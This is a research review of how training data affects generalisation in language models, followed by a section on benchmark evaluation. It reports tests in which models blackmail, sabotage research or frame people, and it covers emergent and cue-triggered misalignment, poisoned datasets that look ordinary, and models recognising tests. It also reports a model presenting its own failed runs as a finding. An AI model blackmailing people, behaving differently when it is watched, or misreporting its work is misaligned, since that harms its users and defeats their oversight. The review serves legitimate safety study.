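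Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of training data that might prevent this. Their three tests give the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most of the comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4, which was pretrained before Anthropic published the tests, so its pretraining data could not have included descriptions of them.

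The most direct approach was to train on scenarios like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an assistant with a strong goal could achieve it by unethical means, and the team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not use those means. For a second dataset, the team had the model write its answers under added instructions, such as acknowledging uncertainty and leaving final decisions to humans, then deleted the instructions before training. The new answers also avoided unethical means, but they more often discussed the ethics of the situation.

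In a third dataset, called difficult advice, the user faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The assistant only helps the user think through the decision.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
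| Test-like scenarios, good actions and ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

These are averages over the three tests, not rates of blackmail alone. The 3 million tokens of advice matched the dataset of 85 million tokens, not the smaller one that gave 3%. (Kutasov and colleagues also describe the result for advice as zero, but the effect they give for one step of their method implies about 1%.)

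The difference between 15% and 3% is good evidence that the reasoning matters, because the datasets covered the same kind of situation and were about the same size. It also agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that worked reasoning helps in mathematics.

The success of the advice data is harder to interpret, because this data differed from the test-like data in its answers as well as its subject. As a last step, Claude rewrote every answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training. The published comparison has no test-like dataset with answers rewritten in the same way, so it can't separate the benefit of the new subject from the benefit of better answers.

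### Why a better test score can hide a problem

The team also ran a broader automated assessment of many kinds of misconduct, which they had not used to design the scenarios. Training on test-like scenarios reduced misconduct on the three tests but not on this assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend.

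Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on data similar to the test for this reason. Suppose a model would misbehave in 20% of all high-stakes situations, and it scores 20% on a test that samples a few of them. That score is a useful warning. If the developers then train on similar situations until the score is 1%, but the model still misbehaves in 20% of the others, they have lost the warning even though most of the problem remains. This is Goodhart's law again, except that developers may decide whether to release a model partly based on the score.

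Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be a real example of narrow training that generalized poorly. Anthropic trained it on test-like scenarios, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. In situations very unlike those scenarios, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which never trained on them. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scenarios.

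*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* proposes a mechanism for such failures. If a model has learned several ways of behaving and uses cues to choose among them, further training may change which one it uses on the training tasks without changing the behaviours themselves. The model can then return to its old behaviour when the cues are absent. The researchers demonstrated this in a model they had built with a mixture of behaviours before applying reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't show that it explains Claude's behaviour.

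### Documents and stories about good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. It may treat the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and act as the AI in such a story would. One piece of supporting evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more on one of the sabotage tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

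They therefore tried to change those expectations. They took a model that had only been pretrained, trained it on new documents written by other models, and then fine-tuned it on a small set of ordinary chats. Some of the documents were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution. Others were stories in which an AI behaves well and the narration explains its decisions. None of the stories focused on blackmail or the other tests.

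A large mixture of these documents reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These rates are for blackmail alone and for a model at a different stage of training, so they aren't comparable with the 22% above. The benefit grew with the size of the dataset up to about 350 million tokens, and it persisted through later reinforcement learning. When the team turned the documents into questions and answers with the same content, the models recalled the constitution less well. The team doesn't know which features of the stories are necessary, and considers it possible that any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work.

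To make the documents varied, Claude first listed about a hundred types, then several subtypes of each, and then wrote several documents for each subtype. The most effective ones imitated ordinary pretraining text or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might write about a country's constitution.

*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) found that training on documents can also unintentionally link two behaviours in a model, so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other, which may be harmful. The link may not be visible before that fine-tuning. Anthropic had tried to use such links for a good purpose, with documents claiming that AIs that follow the constitution in one respect also follow it in others.

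### Safety training that works only in chat

When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety data was conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues now attribute most of the blackmail to this gap, rather than to training that rewarded bad behaviour. They point out that misconduct kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model without the new data. The decline is weak evidence against other causes, because the reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at preventing harm. Training on programming or other practical tasks might have had a different effect.

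MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had reported a related failure in November 2025. They took a model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and had become more generally misaligned, then gave it chat-based safety training. The model then behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) is named for this pattern, in which a model misbehaves only if the prompt contains certain cues.

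Adding variety to the safety data can help even if the variety seems irrelevant. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues started with reinforcement-learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request. They left the request unchanged but added descriptions of tools the model never needed, and made the system prompts (the instructions that set up a conversation) longer and more varied. Scores on the three misconduct tests then improved somewhat faster during training. As with the renamed Sokoban commands in Lin and colleagues' work, varying a feature may have taught the model not to rely on it. The experiment changed both the tools and the system prompts, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

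### Emergent misalignment

Narrow safety training can have too little effect, but narrow harmful training can also change a model's conduct on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant provides code with security flaws, without mentioning them. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The model's accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark also fell to 47.4%.

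Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One had the same requests but secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. According to Dubiński and colleagues, neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. This suggested that the model learned from what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it, rather than from the code itself.

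The second control did produce some misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note. In GPT-4o the effect was only 0.3%.

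Training on harmless-looking data can also change a model's behaviour widely, an effect researchers call weird generalisation. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on outdated names for birds behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century on other topics too. In another experiment, the training data combined about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 innocuous answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Those 90 answers all used an unusual format. In a replication by Dubiński and colleagues, the trained GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt asked for that format.

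Ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects may not be rare accidents. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but cause a chosen behaviour in other contexts. The search found 6,575 of them across eight behaviours. It selected datasets whose effects would surprise a human reader, so the number doesn't measure how common they are in normal training. The results do show that reading a dataset is an unreliable way to check it. The strongest language models predicted the effects better than people did.

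It can also be hard to measure how common emergent misalignment is. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small Qwen model appeared to develop it after fine-tuning on several benign datasets. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they found that the usual scoring method had counted several kinds of response that didn't show broad generalisation.

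### Competing explanations

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona that the model already knows from pretraining. The model has seen many texts by malicious people, and becoming malicious in general is a simple way to make insecure code more likely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) looked for such personas inside models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more interpretable features. Other researchers have found a single direction in a model's internal activity that is similar after training on different harmful datasets, and have argued that models learn general misalignment more easily than misconduct in one subject.

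Another idea is that harmful fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also found the effect in models without any safety training.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of misalignment is ordinary generalisation and depends on similarity to the training data. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they averaged a model's internal representations of the training prompts. They then measured how far 822 other prompts were from that average. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

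The correlation is for groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts, and it comes from whichever layer of the model gave the best result. It therefore probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. That doesn't seem to explain the result for insecure code, where distance and open-endedness were not strongly related.

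Li and colleagues also tested whether different models share a direction. The directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). The medical-advice model became more misaligned when the insecure-code direction was removed from it, so the models do not all share one direction.

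Their evidence against personas is less conclusive. After fine-tuning, a model's harmfulness depended on distance from the training data, but it did not when they asked a model to play an evil character. This is evidence against the idea that the model switches to one evil persona everywhere, but it is compatible with the suggestion by Dubiński and colleagues that models learn conditional personas, which appear only in some contexts.

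### What keeps a narrow lesson narrow

How far misalignment spreads seems to depend more on the task than on the subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, wrote harmful training data for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on one combination at a time and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. For example, a model trained to tutor badly in medicine would tend to tutor badly in finance too, but would be less harmful when summarising.

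They found the same pattern in an artificial language, where they could control how similar the subjects and tasks were. There, misalignment also spread further from tasks the model had learned well, though this result comes from only six tasks. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about format by rewriting harmful advice as Python functions, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, and the advice format had the wider effect. Most tests of emergent misalignment ask open-ended questions, which resemble requests for advice, so they may make misalignment appear to spread further from harmful advice than from harmful code.

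Training data can also tie a lesson to a cue, which keeps the lesson narrow but hides it when the cue is absent. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, harmless chats. They asked the models ordinary questions, with or without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers.

| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, direct | GPT-4.1, Python format |
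|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Including even a small proportion of good chats in the training data made the model look safe in a standard test. But cutting the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% hardly reduced misalignment in GPT-4o when the cue was present.

The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another dataset, recipes contained a poisonous ingredient only if they included fish. After training on a version in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

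Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that good data can even create such a cue. They trained a small model on examples of cheating in programming tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. With that instruction in the prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions about 7% of the time, about as often as before this training. When they added similar examples with neither the instruction nor the cheating, so that only 20% of the data was bad, the rate rose to 16%.

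Their explanation is that the cheating in the first dataset could be tied to either the instruction or the programming tasks, and the model tends to associate it with the tasks. The added examples rule out that association because they have the same tasks but no cheating. The model then associates cheating with the instruction, which can appear in any conversation. The effect of an example therefore depends on what else is in the dataset, so checking examples one by one can miss it.

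A related problem affects inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes bad behaviour seem acceptable, then leave it out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the instruction was left out after training, most of the models claimed to be Hitler in 1% of answers or fewer, instead of 31%. When it was included, they did so nearly every time, and even telling them never to adopt an unexpected character often triggered the claim. Training models on their own answers reduced this kind of problem in some models but did not reliably remove it.

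Good data is more effective when it comes after the bad data than when the two are mixed. Askin and colleagues restored almost normal behaviour by fine-tuning misaligned models on good answers from nearly any one of their twelve combinations. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chats, after which 0.41% of its answers in the Python format were misaligned. The original model's rate was zero, and the rates after mixed training were far higher. A standard test without the Python cue would have found almost no misalignment.

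Several properties of the model matter too. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found a regular relationship between how often a model shows a harmful persona in the training domain, p_in, and in another domain, p_out:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If *a* were −1 and *b* were 1, a rate of 50% in the training domain would give 16% elsewhere, and a rate of 98% would give about 85%. Five models with various training settings fell on roughly the same line. Restricting training to later layers of the network generally made the line less steep, so the behaviour spread less beyond the training domain.

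*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also reports that a lesson learned under one system prompt spreads further if the model's internal state under that prompt is close to its default state. After the researchers used unrelated web text to bring the two states closer, later lessons spread more widely. A model's earlier training can even reverse the effect of fine-tuning. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints from a pretraining run more misaligned and others slightly safer.

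Filtering out harmful text doesn't always stop a model from learning harmful traits. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up traits from a teacher model through data that appears unrelated to them. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment passed to the student even in on-policy distillation, where the student writes all the text itself. The choice of data influenced how misaligned the student became, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks the misalignment affected most.

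### Broadening alignment training, and what is left to test

Models can fail in situations their training did not cover, which is a reason to train them on a broader range. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post by a former researcher on neural networks, compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four, since that lies between familiar examples. It is more likely to fail on a fork with six tines, or a wooden one with two tines seen from below. The post proposes training models on the decisions that matter most, and varying the context of each. These decisions include whether to help copy the model out of its developer's control, whether to accept an argument that its real goal is something else, and whether to use influence over people for their supposed benefit.

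Anthropic's results give some support to both proposals, especially varying the context. But Feng, Srivastava and colleagues found in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (May 2026) that training misconduct classifiers on more varied safety data improved their detection of some unfamiliar failures, but not most.

The post also notes that a model trained to reach particular conclusions about its own goals might reject them if it reasons well and notices that the rest of its training rewards something else, such as seeking power. Another difficulty, raised in the comments, is that nobody has a good way to measure which dimensions of text matter, so developers can't be sure which gaps they are filling.

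The most serious objection in the comments is that developers who train on every important decision they can think of have no unfamiliar decisions left to test whether the model has learned a general principle. One commenter argues that this had already happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the training made the model better at recognising tests. The post's author agrees that the attempt seems to have backfired, but suggests that more varied contexts might have prevented this. Very unusual scenarios can also look artificial, so a model may behave well in them only because it has recognised a test.

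If developers leave dangerous decisions out of training, they preserve the tests but have to rely on good behaviour in ordinary tasks carrying over to the cases that matter most. Kutasov and colleagues compromise by training on advice, documents and varied chats while keeping the blackmail and sabotage scenarios for testing. Even this makes the tests less valuable, because the team compared many versions of its datasets by their scores on those scenarios. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would count that as implicit training on the test task. The broader automated assessment is a better check as long as the team doesn't use it to choose the data.

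Conditional misalignment makes held-out tests even harder to choose, because a test can be new to the model but lack the cue that triggers misconduct. Developers can repeat ordinary questions in the formats and settings that appear in their training data, as Dubiński and colleagues did with the Python string, but this finds only the cues they think to try. According to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), researchers still predict such effects poorly and rely on rules of thumb from past experiments.

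## What comparisons of released models show

Developers rarely publish their training mixtures, so researchers can't sort released models into narrow and diverse groups and compare them. They can, however, give every model the same extra training and see which differences remain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this to find out why newer models score higher than older ones on standard benchmarks, and concluded that the main reason was that newer models had been trained more on the test task.

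### Newer and older models at equal computation

They tested 56 base models (models with no fine-tuning for chat) on MMLU and GSM8K. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and the most recent dated from June 2024. The team compared models trained before November 2023 with later ones, because around that time developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. To adjust for differences in computation, they fitted a regression:

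$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here A is a model's accuracy, ε is noise, and C is the computation used in pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. In the formula, an older model's accuracy stays at r, the accuracy of guessing, until log C reaches c_e, and then rises linearly with log C. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal computation. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

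The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was close to zero on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant. Many older models had improved a lot, while newer ones had gained little, as you would expect if the newer models had already been trained on these tasks.

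The result held when the team moved the cutoff date by two months in either direction. When they divided the models by language instead, those trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning removed that lead too.

### Recreating the gap

If training on the test task explains the gap, giving only some models that training should reproduce it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave copies of the older models one pass through the fine-tuning data and compared them with the originals. The copies led the originals by slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones, which would make sense if some newer models never trained on the test task. The lead disappeared when the team fine-tuned both the copies and the originals further.

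Fine-tuned copies of the older models also resembled newer models in how their scores related to computation. A classifier given only a model's computation and GSM8K score distinguished newer models from older ones with 74% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 53% when distinguishing newer models from the fine-tuned older ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The team also recreated the gap by changing the format of the questions. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag normally use cloze scoring, in which the model never sees a list of options and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. MMLU instead lists four options and asks the model to choose one. With cloze scoring, newer models had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag. When the team rewrote the questions in MMLU's format, newer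 models led by about as much as they did on MMLU, and fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions removed that lead. Newer models also lost their lead on MMLU itself under cloze scoring.

This is good evidence against contamination as the main cause, because a model that had memorised the answers should have kept some advantage when the format changed. It also suggests that newer models scored higher on MMLU mostly because they were better at multiple-choice tests, rather than because they knew more.

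Fine-tuning the models equally also changed how model families compared. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked far better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at about chance level on MMLU. Afterwards, scores in all three families followed about the same trend as computation increased. Individual models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21.

Some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly also depended on training for the task. Older models began to score above chance on MMLU at around 10^22 training operations, but after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples they did so at around 6 × 10^20.

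### What the causal claim assumes

The comparison supports a causal conclusion only if fine-tuning leaves every model equally prepared for the task. Some models had already trained on task data, so this requires that, beyond some point, more such training makes no difference. The disappearance of the gap is some evidence of this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also assume that task data has a similar effect during pretraining and afterwards, which the classifier result supports.

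One analysis divides the effect of a model's date into a part due to training on the test task and a direct part due to other improvements, such as better architectures. It assumes that these effects add up. The part due to test-task training was 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, while the direct part was −0.4 and 0.0. The direct estimate for GSM8K has a standard error of 3.2 points, so newer models could still have had an advantage of up to about six points on that benchmark for other reasons.

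The conclusion is also less striking for GSM8K than for MMLU. For MMLU, familiarity with multiple-choice questions is clearly different from knowledge of history or law. But the fine-tuning data for GSM8K contained 200 million tokens of mathematics, which probably taught the models mathematics as well as the form of the test. Newer models may really have been better at mathematics because they had been trained on more of it, and the older ones caught up by training on it too.

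Equal fine-tuning did not always remove the gap on harder benchmarks. The gap nearly disappeared on GPQA (graduate-level science) and MuSR (multistep reasoning), but shrank by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems. The team suggests that the fine-tuning data was less relevant to these tests. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options per question, the remaining gap was no longer significant. Newer models may also have been better at difficult problems for reasons that this fine-tuning couldn't equalise.

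### Rankings after equal preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended this adjustment into a general method of evaluation. They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, and fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's own training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then measured whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, using Kendall's τ:

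$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of models in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs of models}}$$

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.76 means that they do so for 88%.

| Rankings compared | Original models | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks, on average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
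| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity on new text and the benchmarks | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It was now almost as high between tests of different subjects as between tests of the same subject, so a model's rank on mathematics questions predicted its rank on medical questions fairly well.

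The fine-tuning itself may have made the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on text published in 2025, after the models' release. Base models' perplexity before any fine-tuning predicted their benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78, so the agreement seems to reflect something the models already had. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51, because instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making ordinary text harder for the model to predict.

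Agreement after equal preparation implies that much of the original disagreement came from what each model had been trained on, not from deep differences in ability. A model that does poorly on a task may need only a little training, and how well it can learn one task is a good indication of how well it can learn others. Fine-tuning similarly reduced the differences between models in Xu and Zheng's first experiment.

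These results show that fine-tuning can even out differences between models pretrained on fairly broad mixtures, but they don't show that a narrow mixture is harmless. The 61 models all come from general-purpose families, and none was pretrained on a single kind of text. A model whose pretraining data left out large areas of knowledge might still learn new tasks poorly.

Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as a failure to improve more than a fifth of the models, and these exclusions may have raised the average agreement. Nearly all of the remaining benchmarks are multiple-choice or similar, so they provide little evidence about long, open-ended work. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that base models' scores on knowledge benchmarks correlated only weakly with their results after instruction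 tuning on HealthBench, an open-ended test of health advice. That finding concerns raw benchmark scores, which Zhang and colleagues also consider unreliable for choosing a model to fine-tune.

The amount of preparation can also matter. *No Second Run* (2026) measures how many points a model gains for each tenfold increase in fine-tuning data. Suppose that with 100 examples model A scores 60 and model B scores 50, but each tenfold increase adds 5 points for A and 10 for B. B catches up at 10,000 examples and leads after that, so even when both models get equal preparation, which one scores higher depends on the amount. *No Second Run* reports that such overtaking does happen. It can't have been very common among Zhang and colleagues' models, though, because their benchmarks agreed well despite having training sets of quite different sizes.

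### Preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training questions, and results can depend heavily on what researchers use instead. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) replaces supervised fine-tuning with two rounds of reinforcement learning. The first round trains the model on one question with a known answer, to teach it the format. The second doesn't use the correct answers. The model answers each benchmark question many times, and the training rewards the attempts that give its most common answer. If 9 of 16 attempts at a problem give 12, those 9 are rewarded, even if 12 is wrong.

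The method trains on the test questions but doesn't use their answers, except for the single example. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a benchmark, the models scored nearly the same on both halves. Changing the initial example altered accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems by less than one point, whereas changing the dataset for supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples altered it by more than 16 points. Like the original method, this one brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, closer together.

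Wang and Heckel then applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After equal preparation, the average difference almost disappeared, and the base model scored higher than several of the fine-tuned versions. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

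That may be too strong. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach reasoning habits as well as an answer format, so the preparation may have given the base model much of what the other versions had gained from their own training. Still, the result shows that much of the advantage is easy to reproduce. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on answers from a much stronger model and kept a consistent lead. This agrees with the evidence from fine-tuning experiments that a model can learn things from a strong teacher that it doesn't easily find by practising on its own.

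The method is also useful outside mathematics. On MIMIC-CDM, a clinical diagnosis benchmark with no training set, base models scored poorly at first, but after the preparation their accuracy was comparable to that of doctors. A low score on an unfamiliar specialist test can therefore greatly understate a model's ability.

Equal preparation might also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer can always do better by changing only its own strategy. If evaluators first tune every model on the task, under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the benchmark ranks models by their underlying quality. The proof assumes that each model has such a quality.

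### Three vision-language models

Zou and colleagues compared three released vision-language models, without retraining them, to see whether the pattern of a model's scores matched how much its weights had changed. The models have about 4 billion parameters each, and Zou and colleagues describe them as derived from the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Test | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | AndesVL |
|---|---|---|---|
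| DocVQA (questions about documents) | 95.3 | 92.4 | 96.0 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 84.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday photographs) | 70.9 | 66.3 | 72.2 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 73.7 | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| MathVision (competition mathematics) | 51.6 | 54.4 | 27.1 |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 53.2 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| DynaMath (varied versions of problems) | 65.3 | 35.7 | 21.2 |

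AndesVL does slightly better than the others on documents and charts but far worse on most of the reasoning tests. Its score on MathVision is about half of theirs. Zou and colleagues see this as the pattern to expect from training data concentrated on benchmark-like tasks. That is a reasonable guess, but they don't have the training mixtures, so the main evidence that AndesVL's data was narrow is the same pattern of scores they are trying to explain. AndesVL also nearly matches Qwen3-VL on MathVista, so it isn't weak on every test that involves mathematics.

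The weights don't provide much independent support. In the attention value projections, AndesVL's weights differ from the base model's by about 20%, while in layers 2 to 20 of Qwen3-VL the difference is 140% to 150%. InternVL's weights are as close to the base model's as AndesVL's are, yet it has the best scores of the three on MathVista, MathVision and MMMU-Pro. This doesn't fit Zou and colleagues' suggestion that models whose weights changed more deeply also tend to reason better.

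The figure for Qwen3-VL may not measure adaptation at all. If two matrices have the same overall size and their entries have a mean of about zero and a correlation of r, the relative difference between them is

$$\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

A correlation of 0.98 gives 20%, which matches AndesVL and InternVL, while a correlation of zero gives 141%, which matches the middle layers of Qwen3-VL, where Zou and colleagues found a correlation near zero. These layers are about as different from the base model's as unrelated matrices would be, possibly because Qwen3-VL's developers started from a different checkpoint. If so, the distance from Qwen3-4B-Base is weak evidence of what the model learned from images.

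Another of their measurements does separate InternVL from AndesVL. When the developers added reasoning training, the effective rank of some of InternVL's matrices changed a lot, while AndesVL's barely changed. But with only three models and many possible measurements, it isn't surprising that at least one measurement matches the scores.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Recent models also show gaps between benchmark scores and performance on practical tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index and tests models on work its staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November results for six models, none of which met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied on the index, but Fable scored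 17 points higher on the staff tasks.

A month earlier, their predecessors, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had been about level on both. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each model's work met an average of 65% of the requirements in the grading rubric. On the index, the two models were within about two points of each other. The October test had only 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). With so few tasks, a model can lead by 18 points on average by succeeding on two that the other fails, so the difference in November is less certain than a similar difference on a large benchmark.

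A score of 65% does not mean that a model can do 65% of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee would have to notice the mistake and redo the work. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement.

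The choice of tasks also affects the average. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it well enough on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will keep showing a gap, even as models take over more of the work.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks and real work diverge. Developers sometimes train for particular benchmarks, but benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and their designers often calibrate them against earlier models rather than people. Only the first reason concerns training data. The 17-point difference shows that models with similar benchmark scores can perform differently, but it doesn't show why, because the companies don't publish their training mixtures. Outside researchers can't easily test the training-data explanation by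 giving the models equal fine-tuning, because some commercial providers restrict fine-tuning or don't offer it.

"Real work" also includes many different kinds of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall, ahead of Fable 5.2, although it was weak at software engineering. Two tests of practical work, published within weeks of each other, therefore ranked the two models in opposite orders.

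### The case for a general factor

Despite these differences, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Zhang and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It accounted for 70% of the variation in the original scores and 86% after equal fine-tuning. Among Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%. Models that scored higher on this combination had generally been pretrained with more computation.

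Equal preparation made the models' rankings on different benchmarks converge, and perplexity on ordinary text predicted those rankings. This is strong evidence that the scores reflect a general ability, because neither result would have occurred if each benchmark mostly measured a separate skill. Much of the apparent specialisation in raw scores may come from practice that other models could quickly get.

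The size of the factor depends on which models are compared, though. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any test will separate models that differ so much in size. Suppose a score is the sum of a model's general ability, with a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and a strength specific to that test, with a standard deviation of 4. General ability then accounts for 100/116 of the variance, or 86%. Among leading models of similar ability, the standard deviation of general ability might be only 2 points. If the specific strengths vary as much as before, general ability's share falls to 4/20, or 20%, and the specific strengths determine most of the rankings.

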